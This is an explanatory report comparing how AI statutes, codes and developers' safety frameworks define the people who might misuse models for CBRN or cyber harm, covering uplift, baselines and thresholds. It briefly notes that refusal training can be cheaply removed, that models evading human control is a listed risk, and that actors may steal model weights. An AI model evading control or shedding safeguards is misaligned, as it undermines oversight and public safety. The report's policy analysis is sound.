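# How AI laws and developers' safety frameworks describe the people who might misuse a model

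## What it means for a rule to define a threat actor

Companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, test new models for their capacity to help someone build a weapon or attack a computer network. Much of this testing is guided by the companies' own safety frameworks, which are published documents that set out which model abilities a developer considers dangerous, how it tests for them and what safeguards it adds when it finds them. Since 2023 governments have also written rules on these dangers, including the European Union's AI Act and its code of practice, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. All of these texts deal with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, and most also deal with cyberattacks, but they differ in how they describe the people who might misuse a model. Developers often name a kind of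 person or group, such as someone with an undergraduate science degree or a well-funded team of experts, while legislators and regulators mostly have not done so.

A threat actor is a person or group who might use, or steal, an AI model to cause serious harm. Someone who consults a model while planning an attack is a misuse actor. A spy agency that copies a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) is also a threat actor, but theft requires different safeguards, and rules usually cover it separately. Actor tiers are classes of actor ranked by skill or resources (novice, expert, state programme).

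### Thresholds, uplift and baselines

Most safety frameworks are based on capability thresholds, levels of model ability at which the developer must add stronger safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), a brief from an industry body of leading developers, explains why companies settled on this type. The computing power used in training is easy to measure but a poor guide to danger, and the probability of a catastrophe is what everyone cares about but is very hard to estimate. Capability is a better guide to danger than computing power and easier to estimate than the probability of a catastrophe. The Forum found that six members' frameworks use slight variations of one biological threshold: whether a model significantly enables people with limited scientific expertise to obtain, produce or deploy a biological threat, compared with other available resources.

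That sentence depends on uplift, which is how much a model improves an actor's chance of success over what the actor could do without it. For an actor *a* and a defined task,

uplift(*a*) = P(success for *a* with the model) − P(success for *a* with the baseline alone),

where the baseline is the set of tools and information the actor already has. The actor appears in both terms. Until someone chooses *a*, the formula has no value, and a threshold set on it cannot be crossed or missed. This is the sense in which a threshold about helping someone is incomplete until it specifies whom. (A threshold about what a model does unaided escapes the problem. OpenAI's framework has one of these, for a model that could carry out the full synthesis of a biological threat with no human involved.)

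Researchers who study model testing have reached much the same view. Zhang's master's project at Tsinghua University, *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), argues that nobody can reliably interpret a test result without knowing which actor the testers had in mind, and that two laboratories that assume different actors are measuring changes from different baselines. The U.S. AI Safety Institute's draft voluntary guidance, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), describes misuse risk as "not a function of the model alone" and recommends that developers write threat profiles before training. Each profile names the actor, the chain of tasks leading to harm, the tasks the model could help with, and the harm itself.

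Uplift is hard to define even when the threat actor has been specified. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) calls it "not well defined" and recommends counting mistakes at each stage of a laboratory protocol, because a single pass-or-fail result leaves out too much information. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as a main label, partly because the word implies that the effect is an improvement.

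### Five features that fix an actor

A text defines a threat actor to the extent that two developers reading it separately would have to test the same sort of person under the same conditions. This depends mostly on five features: skill, money and time, group size, intent, and baseline.

Studies use the word "novice" for people with different levels of training. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, a study by Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) required biology participants to have completed at least one college course in a field such as microbiology, and excluded anyone who had finished a degree in the life sciences. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes recruits with no background in science, technology, engineering or mathematics and at most an undergraduate education. *LLM Novice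 Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) counted as biology novices both ten people from subjects such as English and philosophy and 47 people with technical backgrounds who could program in Python. A philosophy student who had never taken a biology course would qualify as a novice in the last two studies but would not meet Amazon's course requirement.

Money and time determine how many times an actor can fail and try again, and money also buys more use of the model. Zhang divides budgets into five tiers, from under $1,000 to over $10 million, and time into five more, from under a day to over six months. The lower budget tiers are based partly on a study of forty terrorist plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013, nearly all of which cost less than $50,000. In Gupta and colleagues' scenarios, the attacker had $7,500, or $75,000 for the nuclear case. Depending on the reader,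 "well-resourced" could describe an actor with almost any of these budgets.

Group size changes what an actor can do with the same information. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), lone actors mainly get information and troubleshooting help from a model and still have to do the physical work themselves, while organised groups can pool skills and equipment to turn that information into an operation. The review recommends that developers report uplift separately for each type of user and level of expertise.

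Intent makes someone a threat actor, but knowing their intent is not enough to judge what they can do. Cybersecurity standards record intent and capability separately. OASIS, a standards body, includes "presumed intent" in its format for describing attackers, and the worked example in its *Identifying a Threat Actor Profile* lists a criminal group's goal (stealing credit card credentials), expertise and resources in separate fields. The EU Code's phrase "malicious actors" therefore specifies intent but not skill, money or size. Zhang's taxonomy, by contrast, has six attributes for capacity and none for intent. Testers cannot recruit people for malice, but Gupta and colleagues gave participants a page about a fictional attacker's life and motives and asked them to plan in that role.

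The baseline is part of the definition because it describes what the actor can already use without the model. The Frontier Model Forum found two approaches among its members in May 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic compared their models with the tools of a fixed year (2021 and 2023 respectively), while Amazon compared its models with whatever was publicly available at the time. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) makes a similar distinction between static historical standards and marginal risk. A current baseline rises with every release, so each new model can look only slightly more dangerous than the last while the absolute danger increases. A fixed year prevents that drift, but the comparison becomes outdated.

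A description of an actor can specify nearly all of this. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a five-level scale that the research organisation RAND published in 2024 to classify people who steal models. The middle level is an operation comparable to ten experienced information-security professionals working for several months with up to $1 million, major existing attack infrastructure and no prior access to the target. The same level includes insiders, who have less money and skill but much more access. Few descriptions of misuse actors are nearly as detailed.

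### An invented example

Suppose, using invented figures, that a model raises the chance of completing a defined laboratory task from 5% to 25% for a person with a biology degree, and from 60% to 65% for a trained specialist. Uplift counts as significant here if it is at least 10 percentage points. This threshold is borrowed from Gupta and colleagues, who required both an increase of at least a tenth of the scale and statistical significance.

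| Threshold refers to | Who counts | Uplift | Does the model cross it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | The biology graduate | 20 points | Yes |
| Experts | The specialist | 5 points | No |
| "Malicious actors" | Either or both | 5 to 20 points | Depends on whom the developer tests |

In the third row, a developer can release the model without further safeguards if it tests specialists, but not if it tests graduates. If it averages the two groups' results, the outcome still depends on how many of each it recruits, which the rule does not specify. When graduates make up a share *w* of the people tested, the average uplift is 20*w* + 5(1 − *w*), which reaches 10 points only when *w* is at least one third.

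The result in the first row also depends on the definition of a novice and on the baseline. A finished biology degree puts the graduate above the ceiling for novices in Amazon's study, but the graduate clearly meets OpenAI's 2025 wording, "anyone with a basic relevant technical background". If a rival's free model already brings the graduate to 18%, a developer using current tools as its baseline would report a gain of only 7 points for the same model and stay under the line.

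The experts' 5-point gain can still be harmful. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* argues that states and similarly equipped groups may gain less in relative terms because they start high, but that a modest improvement could matter more in absolute terms when combined with specialist staff and advanced facilities. If the specialist's weapon would kill ten times as many people as the graduate's, and both try equally often, the specialist's 5 points add more expected deaths than the graduate's 20. A sensible threshold for experts might need to be lower or use a different task.

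Gupta and colleagues left experts out of their study. They argue that experts' existing ability would inflate the measured effect, and that most safety frameworks are concerned with people who could not otherwise pose a credible threat. The first reason seems weak for a study with a control group, because existing ability raises the scores of both groups and cancels out when they are compared. In the invented example, adding specialists lowers the average effect. The second reason is a fair reading of most frameworks, but it is a policy choice and limits what the results can show. *Beam Model Technical Report* has the same limit. Of its 20 participants, ten used Beam and ten used another model, Kimi, and 17 scored zero. The report concludes that neither model offers material biological uplift "to novice threat actors". A study this small provides only thin evidence about novices and none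 about trained biologists.

### The person helped and the quality of the help

Some wording describes the help a model gives rather than the person who receives it. SB 53, for example, uses the phrase "expert-level assistance". "Expert" here describes the standard of the assistance, so the recipient could be a schoolteacher or a weapons scientist. Amazon's threshold describes both the help and the recipient, requiring expert-level instruction and material uplift for "a non-subject matter expert".

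Gupta and colleagues measured the two things on one model, and the results came apart. Their 527 non-expert participants wrote attack plans on paper, some with the model and some with only ordinary internet search, and specialists graded the plans without knowing which were which. On the quality of the help, graders put the model's instruction at expert level or above in 69% of the chemical cases they rated, 68% of the radiological, 26% of the nuclear and 19% of the biological. All four figures exceeded the study's 10% line. On the person helped, the model produced material uplift in the radiological domain only. (Amazon then added safeguards, and on retesting the model no longer exceeded the thresholds.)

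A rule about the quality of help would have covered this model in four domains, and a rule about non-experts would have covered it in one. The gap has at least two possible explanations: participants could not use good instruction, or internet search had already given them most of what they needed. It also depends partly on the threshold the researchers chose. If they had required expert-level ratings in half of cases, only the chemical and radiological domains would have qualified. Still, the two kinds of rule measure different things, and a developer can satisfy one while failing the other.

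### Kinds of instrument, and who does the defining

The comparison covers four kinds of text. A statute is a law that a legislature passes, and it binds the developers it covers, usually under threat of penalties. A code of practice explains in more detail how to meet a statute's duties. For example, a developer may sign the EU Code to show compliance with the AI Act, or show compliance by other means. A technical standard is a set of definitions and methods that a standards body agrees on, such as the OASIS format for describing attackers. It generally binds nobody until a law or contract refers to it. A voluntary framework is a developer's own document, which the developer can rewrite. When a developer writes one to meet a legal duty, it becomes a compliance framework, though the text may hardly change.

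*From Principles to Rules* (2024), a paper on regulating advanced AI, treats how detailed a requirement should be and who should specify it as separate decisions. Applying this distinction to threat actors gives three senses in which a rule can define one.

The strictest way for a rule to define a threat actor is to describe the actor in its text. A law could specify one person with at most a bachelor's degree in biology, $50,000 and a year to spend, and the tools of 2023. Every developer would then have to test for that same person, and the legislature would have to amend the law when that person was no longer the right one to worry about.

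In the second sense, the developer defines the threat actor, and an authority reviews the definition and can demand a different one. How much this constrains the developer depends on whether the authority has the staff and expertise to object.

In the third case, the developer decides alone. Amazon's 2025 framework referred to "material uplift" for a non-expert, and *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticised it for never defining how much uplift is material. Amazon's researchers later supplied a figure, along with lower and upper limits on who counts as a non-expert. Both definitions are careful, but the voluntary framework did not require anyone outside the company to approve them. Comparisons between companies have the same problem. When *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) sets out where models stand, it reports each company's assessment of itself against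 its own threshold.

A duty to publish does not by itself move a rule from the third sense to the second, because outsiders can read and criticize the developer's definition but none of them can change it. The three senses apply separately to each feature of a threat actor. For example, a statute that refers to "malicious actors" defines intent in the text but leaves skill, money, group size and baseline to the developer. Other provisions of the same law determine whether an authority ever reviews those four choices.

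## The first legal wordings, 2023 to 2024

Most early official texts on advanced AI refer to models lowering the barriers to building a weapon. The phrase means little unless the text specifies whose barriers, because what stops a schoolteacher may not slow down a virologist. In October 2023, a U.S. executive order specified non-experts, and a code of conduct that the G7 countries issued the same day mentioned non-state actors. The EU's AI Act of 2024 repeats much of the G7 wording but mentions neither group.

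### The White House commitments and Executive Order 14110

The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), a list of voluntary commitments from July 2023, contains an early version of the phrase. Seven companies, including OpenAI, had accepted the commitments when the White House announced them (Associated Press, 2023). They promised to test new models for biological, chemical and radiological dangers, including whether a system could "lower barriers to entry for weapons development, design, acquisition, or use". The wording does not mention who might use the system this way. The September version, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), repeats the words about barriers and adds only that companies should consider each risk where it is relevant to the model.

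President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2023), on 30 October 2023. It defines a "dual-use foundation model" as a widely applicable model, trained on broad data and with at least tens of billions of parameters, that performs well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Its first example of such a task is "substantially lowering the barrier of entry for non-experts" to make, obtain or use CBRN weapons. The second is "enabling powerful offensive cyber operations", and the order does not say who would run them. The third and last is evading human control, which may not involve anyone misusing the model.

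"Non-experts" covers only skill, one of the five features, and the order does not define the term. It is broader than "novices" because it takes in anyone below the top of the skill scale, which could include a biology graduate or even a trained chemist attempting virology. The definition does not specify money, time or group size. "Lowering" implies a comparison, but the definition does not state which tools the non-expert already has. It also introduces its examples with "such as by", so a model that helped only experts could still meet the definition if the risk were serious enough.

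The definition also covers models that "could be easily modified" to perform dangerous tasks, and models with safeguards meant to block such use. The reason, according to Paul Scharre (2023) of CNAS, a Washington think tank, is that companies train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but someone can train those refusals away, often for a few hundred dollars. The definition therefore involves a second person, the one who modifies the model, and the order does not specify that person's skill either. A change that is easy for a machine-learning engineer may be impossible for the non-expert who wants the weapon, who would then need an engineer to share the modified model.

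The term "non-experts" had little practical effect. Until the Commerce Department set its own technical conditions, the order's reporting duties applied to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, with a lower threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. A company could therefore work out whether it had to report without deciding who counted as a non-expert. The reporting duties also referred to "non-state actors" instead of "non-experts", requiring companies to share the results of any tests they had run on whether a model lowered the barrier to biological weapons for non-state actors.

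President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025 through Executive Order 14148, less than fifteen months after Biden signed it. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* notes that some tasks in Executive Order 14409, issued in 2026, resemble those in the revoked order.

### The G7 code and the EU AI Act

The European Commission's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Advanced AI Systems* (2023) dates the voluntary G7 code to 30 October 2023, the day Biden signed his order. In the version that Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs publishes, developers commit to consider how their systems can "lower barriers to entry, including for non-state actors, for weapons development" and use. As in the U.S. order, the entry on cyberattacks mentions no actor.

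Non-state actors and non-experts are different groups. A microbiologist with a doctorate who plans an attack alone is a non-state actor but an expert, while an untrained conscript in a state weapons programme is a non-expert who works for a state. "Non-state" describes whom a person works for, which is not one of the five features, though it may suggest a smaller budget. A developer that tested only trained specialists would have chosen the wrong people for the order's CBRN example but suitable ones for the G7 code. The code does not rule out states, because it uses the word "including".

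Recital 110, in the preamble to the AI Act, lists CBRN risks, "such as the ways in which barriers to entry can be lowered ...". Neither this clause nor the one on offensive cyber capabilities mentions who might misuse a model. The recital refers to intent only in general terms, as "potential intentional misuse".

There is good evidence that the drafters worked from the G7 code or a close relative of it. They attribute their list to "international approaches". Both texts warn about models "training other models" and about a chain reaction that could affect "an entire city, an entire domain activity or an entire community". Both also contain the odd phrase "design acquisition", where the White House commitments of July had a comma between two separate items. Deleting "for non-state actors" from the G7 sentence leaves the recital's "including for weapons development". It looks as though someone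 removed those words and changed nothing else, but this is an inference from the wording, and the drafters may have used an earlier draft that never mentioned non-state actors. The recital does not explain the omission. The legal effect was probably small, since the G7 phrase excluded nobody, but without it the Act does not indicate what kind of person might misuse a model. A European Commission question-and-answer page on general-purpose models paraphrases the recital as "the lowering of barriers for chemical or biological weapons development", again without specifying for whom.

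A recital helps courts and regulators interpret a law but does not impose duties. The definition that matters legally is in the European Commission's *Article 3*, where point 65 defines systemic risk as a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models" that has a significant impact on the EU market. The impact can come from the models' reach or from actual or foreseeable harm to matters such as public health, safety and fundamental rights. Point 64 defines high-impact capabilities as those that equal or surpass what developers have recorded in "the most advanced general-purpose AI models". (These are the definitions of the 2024 text. The EU amended the Act in July 2026 through Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which simplifies how its rules take effect.)

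Uplift is the difference between what a person can do with a model and without it, but the Act compares the model with other models. The independent experts who chaired the drafting of the EU Code treat this comparison between models as the core of the definition. In their statement introducing the *Safety & Security Chapter*, they wrote that they expected only about 5 to 15 companies to fall under the systemic risk duties. They also warned that the Act's computing threshold, 10^25 operations, might soon cover hundreds of models that are no longer among the most advanced.

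The two comparisons can give different answers. Suppose a frontier model and a model two years behind it each raise a biology graduate's chance of success from 5% to 25%. On the chairs' reading, only the frontier model's risk would clearly count as systemic, even though both models help the graduate equally. A sensible argument for this reading is that regulating the newest model for such help achieves less once older models offer the same help.

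The Act still involves the actor indirectly, because point 2 of the same article defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. The probability that somebody uses a model to build a weapon depends on how many people try, how skilled they are and what they can afford. A developer that estimates this probability has to assume something about those people, even if it never writes the assumption down. The Act's definition of "reasonably foreseeable misuse" is little help, because it refers to "reasonably foreseeable human behaviour" without describing the humans, and it applies to AI systems, the products that companies build on top of models.

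### California's SB 1047

California came closest to turning these ideas into enforceable state law in 2024. Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 would have required developers to write safety protocols, test for severe harms and hold back models that posed an unreasonable risk. It would have applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train. The legislature passed the bill in August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September. Its description of harm changed several times before it passed.

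The March 2024 version of the bill used the term "hazardous capability". The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), an analysis of the bill, explains that this meant a capability that someone could use to cause listed harms, such as mass casualties from a CBRN weapon, in a way that would be "significantly more difficult to cause without access to ...". This is close to the idea of uplift, measured against a world without such models, but it does not specify who would find the harm more difficult to cause. Elsewhere the same version referred to the risk that "an individual" might use the model to cause harm, which suggests someone acting alone but implies nothing about that person's training or money. It also counted capabilities that would appear only after modification by "third-party experts", which specified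 the skill of the people modifying the model but not of the person who would then use it.

By June the bill's central term was "critical harm". The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) summarised the term as a list of outcomes, including mass casualties from a CBRN weapon and at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The summary does not compare these outcomes with what people could do without the model.

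The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), again included a comparison, and this one mentioned a person. It defined critical harm as listed harms that a model "caused or materially enabled". It excluded harm from information that was "reasonably publicly accessible by an ordinary person" from sources other than a covered model (one large enough to fall under the bill). The "ordinary person" here is part of the baseline, showing how easily someone could have found the information elsewhere, and is not a description of the attacker.

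This has some odd consequences. Uplift compares an actor with that same actor, but under SB 1047 the attacker could be anyone and the comparison was always with an ordinary person. Imagine that a model explains a technique from a specialist journal to a trained virologist, who could have found the article in an afternoon. The virologist gains almost nothing, yet the developer could not rely on the exclusion if an ordinary person would not reasonably have found the article. A bill that excluded all publicly available information would have let the developer off. (SB 53, the successor to SB 1047, has a similar exclusion without the ordinary person, as the Assembly's privacy committee later summarised it.)

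Information from other covered models also did not count toward the exclusion, so a developer could not argue that its model was harmless on the grounds that a rival's equally large model already gave the same answer. A baseline of current tools can rise as those tools improve. The rule only partly limited that rise, because smaller models fell outside the definition of a covered model and still counted as ordinary sources.

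SB 1047 did describe one threat actor in detail, but in its rules on protecting the model. Developers had to guard against unauthorised access, misuse and unsafe modification, including by "advanced persistent threats or other sophisticated actors". The bill defined an advanced persistent threat as "an adversary with sophisticated levels of expertise and significant resources", and listed its methods (cyber, physical and deceptive) and its usual aims, such as stealing information. The definition therefore covers skill, resources and intent, though it gives no figures. It matches almost word for word one that the U.S. National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had used in cybersecurity for more than a decade. This may partly explain why the bill is so much more specific about these attackers than about people who might build a weapon. Legislators could copy a standard description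 of a sophisticated hacker, but there was no comparable one for a biology novice.

The developer would have chosen whom to test to represent the people who might misuse the model to build weapons. The bill required a testing procedure that took "reasonable care" to evaluate whether the model posed an unreasonable risk, and a protocol detailed enough for a third party to check whether the developer had followed it. Outside auditors would have reviewed compliance every year from 2026. The Attorney General could have read the unredacted protocol and sued. The state might then have argued that a developer who tested only experts, or only novices, had not taken reasonable care. That would have given an authority some say over how these people were defined, but only case by case and probably after a dispute had begun.

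Newsom's reasons for the veto had little to do with how the bill described people who might misuse a model. The Assembly committee's later analysis, *SB 53* (2025), quotes him as agreeing that California should not wait for a catastrophe, but objecting to a solution "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". He also wanted rules that could keep pace with the technology, and called for "severe consequences for bad actors" without describing them.

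### Leaving the definition to developers

Two other texts from 2024 openly left the choice of actor to developers. In May, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments and agreed to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, in France in early 2025. Each company was to set its own thresholds at which a model's severe risks would be intolerable without adequate safeguards, and to explain how it had chosen them. The commitments encouraged companies to take advice on the thresholds, including from their home governments where appropriate, but no government could insist on a different one. They did not specify whose abilities a threshold should refer to.

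The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) argues for frameworks of this type, in which a company commits in advance to certain safeguards if a model turns out to have certain abilities. People who disagree about how close the danger is can then still agree on what to do if it comes. This is an advantage, but companies may agree on less than they appear to if one has a novice in mind and another a team of specialists. Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had already published relatively detailed frameworks by then, so other companies had some examples to copy.

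The other text is AI 800-1, the U.S. AI Safety Institute guidance on misuse discussed in the previous section, which recommends writing threat profiles before training. It came out of Executive Order 14110, which gave NIST 270 days to write guidelines on developing AI safely, according to a chart by the law firm Brownstein. That deadline fell in late July 2024. NIST published a first draft of AI 800-1 that month and a second in January 2025, the month Trump revoked the order.

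A developer that follows AI 800-1 therefore has to write down which actors it has in mind, rather than just refer to "malicious actors". The Seoul commitments did not require this. But the guidance is voluntary and does not prescribe one actor for everyone, so two developers could both follow it and test for misuse by different kinds of people. Writing down the choice of actor does make it easier to see and criticise.

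None of these texts fixes how much money or time a person misusing the model has, or whether that person works alone.

| Text | Who might misuse the model | Features the wording fixes | Who decides the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, 2023 | Not specified | None | The developer |
| Executive Order 14110, 2023 | "Non-experts" in the CBRN example | Skill, loosely | The developer, with federal guidance |
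| G7 code, 2023 | "Non-state actors", among others, for CBRN | None of the five | The developer |
| AI Act, 2024 | Not specified | Intent, in recital 110 only | The developer, with a code of practice to follow |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | Not specified | None | The developer |
| SB 1047 as passed, 2024 | Not specified for weapons | Part of the baseline ("an ordinary person") | The developer, subject to audits and lawsuits |
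| NIST AI 800-1 drafts, 2024 and 2025 | Whoever the developer's threat profile describes | None in advance | The developer |

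## How developers came to name actors in their thresholds, 2023 to 2025

In September 2023, a few weeks before President Biden's executive order mentioned non-experts, developers began describing the people who might misuse a model. Their first descriptions were about as vague as the governments'. By the spring of 2025, Anthropic had specified a level of education, a time limit and a baseline year. In May, the company put stronger safeguards on a new model because it could not show that the model would be safe if people fitting that description used it.

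### The first descriptions, 2023

Anthropic (2023) put the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy into effect on 19 September 2023. The policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely modelled on the U.S. biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous organisms. A model needed ASL-3 safeguards if access to it would substantially increase the risk of a deliberate catastrophe, on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It might do so by giving more people dangerous capabilities, lowering costs or enabling new kinds of attack.

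This wording does not specify a level of skill. Anthropic expected the risk to come first from "non-state attackers". A footnote explains that these include hacker groups, terrorist groups and industrial spies, but not the roughly ten non-state groups with the resources of a state. Like "non-state actors" in the G7 code a month later, "non-state attackers" mainly describes who people work for.

Anthropic defined the baseline more carefully, measuring the increase in risk against what people could already do with resources such as search engines and textbooks. It excluded other companies' language models from the comparison, and California's SB 1047 later excluded large models in a similar way.

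The policy did not specify an actor, but an appendix committed Anthropic to working out "which actors, with what goals, might try to execute what type of attack". Anthropic also raised the possibility of experiments comparing people with and without access to the model, all with about as much expertise as real threat actors. To recruit participants, researchers would first have to decide how much expertise those actors have.

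OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, published in December 2023, separated its levels of CBRN risk by the education of the person a model could help. A model reached "medium" if it meaningfully helped "existing experts in CBRN-related advanced fields" create a known threat, "high" if it did the same for "anyone with basic training in a relevant field", such as an introductory undergraduate biology course, and "critical" if it did so for "anyone". A model could also reach either of the top two levels by enabling an expert to develop a new kind of threat, and it would be critical if it could make a threat with no human involved.

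The choice of person affected which models OpenAI could release, because it allowed only those that scored medium or below once safeguards were in place. A model that helped trained specialists copy a known weapon could therefore be released, while one that gave a first-year biology student the same help could not. OpenAI's reason was that experts "already have significant domain expertise and reputation". The point about expertise is an argument about uplift, since experts have less to gain from a model. The point about reputation seems to be about intent, on the assumption that people with careers to lose are less likely to attack anyone.

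### From non-experts to science graduates

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (May 2024) had one biological threshold for helping a non-expert develop known threats and another for helping an expert develop new ones. It defined an expert as someone with a PhD or above but gave no level for the non-expert, who could be anyone from a school leaver to someone about to finish a doctorate.

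Anthropic specified the lower tier in more detail that October. Under version 2.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), a model crossed the threshold if it could significantly help "individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds (e.g., undergraduate STEM degrees)" make or acquire CBRN weapons and deploy them. According to an appendix, Anthropic would compare what potential attackers could achieve with full access to the model with what they could achieve using "2023-level online resources", assuming they had funding, up to a year and "no initial specialized expertise".

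This description covers more of the five features than any official text of 2023 or 2024 did when describing people who might build a weapon. It gives a skill level with an example, a time limit and a fixed baseline. It doesn't specify an amount of funding, and "individuals or groups" allows any number of people. Anthropic said it was worried about this tier because such a model "could greatly increase the number of actors who could cause this sort of damage".

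The description leaves it unclear whether a biology graduate would qualify. A biology graduate has an undergraduate STEM degree but may also have some specialised expertise, which the appendix rules out. When Anthropic later compared its models with people on questions about biological weapons, it counted people with STEM degrees as novices and people with degrees in the relevant field as "intermediates". On that reading, the person in the threshold is closer to a physics graduate than to a biology graduate. The summary and the appendix also describe the task differently. The summary requires help to "create/obtain and deploy" a weapon, while the appendix refers to "obtaining, producing, or deploying" one, so a model that helped only with production would clearly count under the appendix but might not under the summary.

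The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, dated 15 April 2025, refers to a "novice" instead of a person with basic training, and defines the term as "anyone with a basic relevant technical background". A model crosses the "High" threshold if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create known biological or chemical threats. "Counterfactual" here means beyond what they could have managed without the model, and the baseline is unlimited access to the tools of 2021, before ChatGPT existed. OpenAI made the baseline more exact, but it dropped the example of the biology course, which had been the best clue to how much background was "basic".

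The two companies' lower tiers cover overlapping but different groups of people. A physics graduate who has never studied biology meets Anthropic's example, but may have no "relevant" background for a biological weapon under OpenAI's definition. A student who left university after a year of biology fits OpenAI's wording quite well, but doesn't meet Anthropic's example because they have no degree.

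### Experts and state programmes

Upper tiers cover people who could already do some of the work. OpenAI's 2025 version kept the expert at its "Critical" level, where the model enables "an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat vector", such as a new agent comparable to those in the most dangerous class on the U.S. Centers for Disease Control's list. The threshold table defines "novice" but not "expert", so it is unclear from the table whether someone with a new PhD would count as an expert.

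OpenAI also removed two of its 2023 tests, each of which had its own level. One was whether a model could help existing experts create known threats, and the other was whether it could help "anyone", even someone with no training. OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological weapons to a list of subjects for further research, in an entry that mentions no actor.

Anthropic added a higher threshold, CBRN-4, in version 2.1 of its policy on 31 March 2025, and named the existing one CBRN-3. CBRN-4 is the ability to substantially uplift "moderately resourced state programs (with relevant expert teams)", for example by designing new weapons or greatly speeding up existing work. Under Anthropic's working definition, a model reaches this threshold if it could bring a team with the skills of "entry-level PhD biologists" close to "a world-class, state-backed bioweapons team".

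This definition describes where the team starts and where it has to end up, so it comes closer than the lower tier to stating how much help is too much. It is also the only one of these thresholds that clearly refers to a team. But a state programme differs from a group of recent PhDs because a state can supply secure laboratories and years of funding. The working definition mentions only skills, and it sets no time limit or baseline year.

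Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) took effect on 14 May and left both tiers unchanged. The wording stayed the same until Anthropic (2026) rewrote the policy the following February.

For cyberattacks, neither company described the attacker. Anthropic kept "cyber operations" on a list of capabilities to watch and defined it by what a model could do, such as finding chains of unknown software flaws. OpenAI's 2025 cyber thresholds describe attacks that a model automates. The attacker's skill matters less if the model does the work, though someone still has to choose the target.

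### Resources in place of skill

In February 2025, Google DeepMind instead replaced the non-expert and the expert with a single actor defined by resources. The new CBRN threshold covered a model that could "significantly assist a low-resourced actor with dual-use scientific protocols" and so substantially increase that actor's ability to cause mass casualties. Dual-use protocols are laboratory methods with both peaceful and harmful uses.

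A virologist working alone with no money counts as low-resourced, but a wealthy cult with no scientists does not. The 2024 wording would have classified them the other way round. "Resources" could be read to include skill, which would bring the two versions closer, but the threshold does not define the word. In September 2025 Google DeepMind widened the description to actors with low to medium resources, and tied the threshold to whether the model's help would add severe expected harm in a set of reference scenarios. As with the AI Act's definition of risk, the developer has to make further assumptions about these people, here when it writes the scenarios.

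Four other companies published frameworks in February 2025, around the deadline they had accepted in Seoul. Meta's framework sorts outcomes partly by the skill of the people a model would enable, from low to moderate to high. Amazon's CBRN threshold refers to "a non-subject matter expert". Its cyber threshold refers to a moderately skilled actor and, unusually, describes that actor's education, giving an undergraduate-level understanding of offensive operations as the example. According to the Frontier Model Forum, Microsoft's framework is one of six that share a biological threshold about people with limited scientific expertise.

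xAI's framework, which it issued as a draft in February and revised in August, has no actor tier. Its main test for release is how often the model answers requests that it should refuse, with a limit of fewer than one in 20. This avoids having to define a novice, but it gives the same weight to an answer that would transform an attacker's chances as to one the attacker already knew.

The table scores each description on the five features. "Fixed" means two developers would probably make much the same choice, and "loose" means the wording mentions the feature but leaves a wide choice. An intent to cause harm is implicit in all of these texts, but the thresholds don't specify a motive.

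| Framework | Actor in the CBRN threshold | Skill | Money and time | Group size | Intent | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0, Sept 2023 | "Non-state attackers" | No | No | No | Implied | Loose: search engines, textbooks |
| OpenAI Beta, Dec 2023 | Existing experts; people with basic training; "anyone" | Loose, with an example for basic training | No | No | Implied | Loose: existing resources |
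| Google DeepMind, May 2024 | Non-expert; expert with a PhD | Loose for the non-expert, fixed for the expert | No | No | Implied | Loose: other means |
| Anthropic 2.0 to 2.2, lower tier, from Oct 2024 | People with "basic technical backgrounds" | Nearly fixed: undergraduate STEM degree | Time fixed at up to a year, money loose | No | Implied | Fixed: online resources of 2023 |
| Anthropic 2.1 and 2.2, upper tier, from March 2025 | "Moderately resourced state programs" | Nearly fixed: entry-level PhD biologists | Loose | Loose: a team | Implied | No |
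| OpenAI version 2, April 2025 | "Novice"; expert | Loose | No | No | Implied | Fixed for novices: tools of 2021 |
| Google DeepMind, Feb and Sept 2025 | Low-resourced, later low- to medium-resourced | No | Loose | No | Implied | No |
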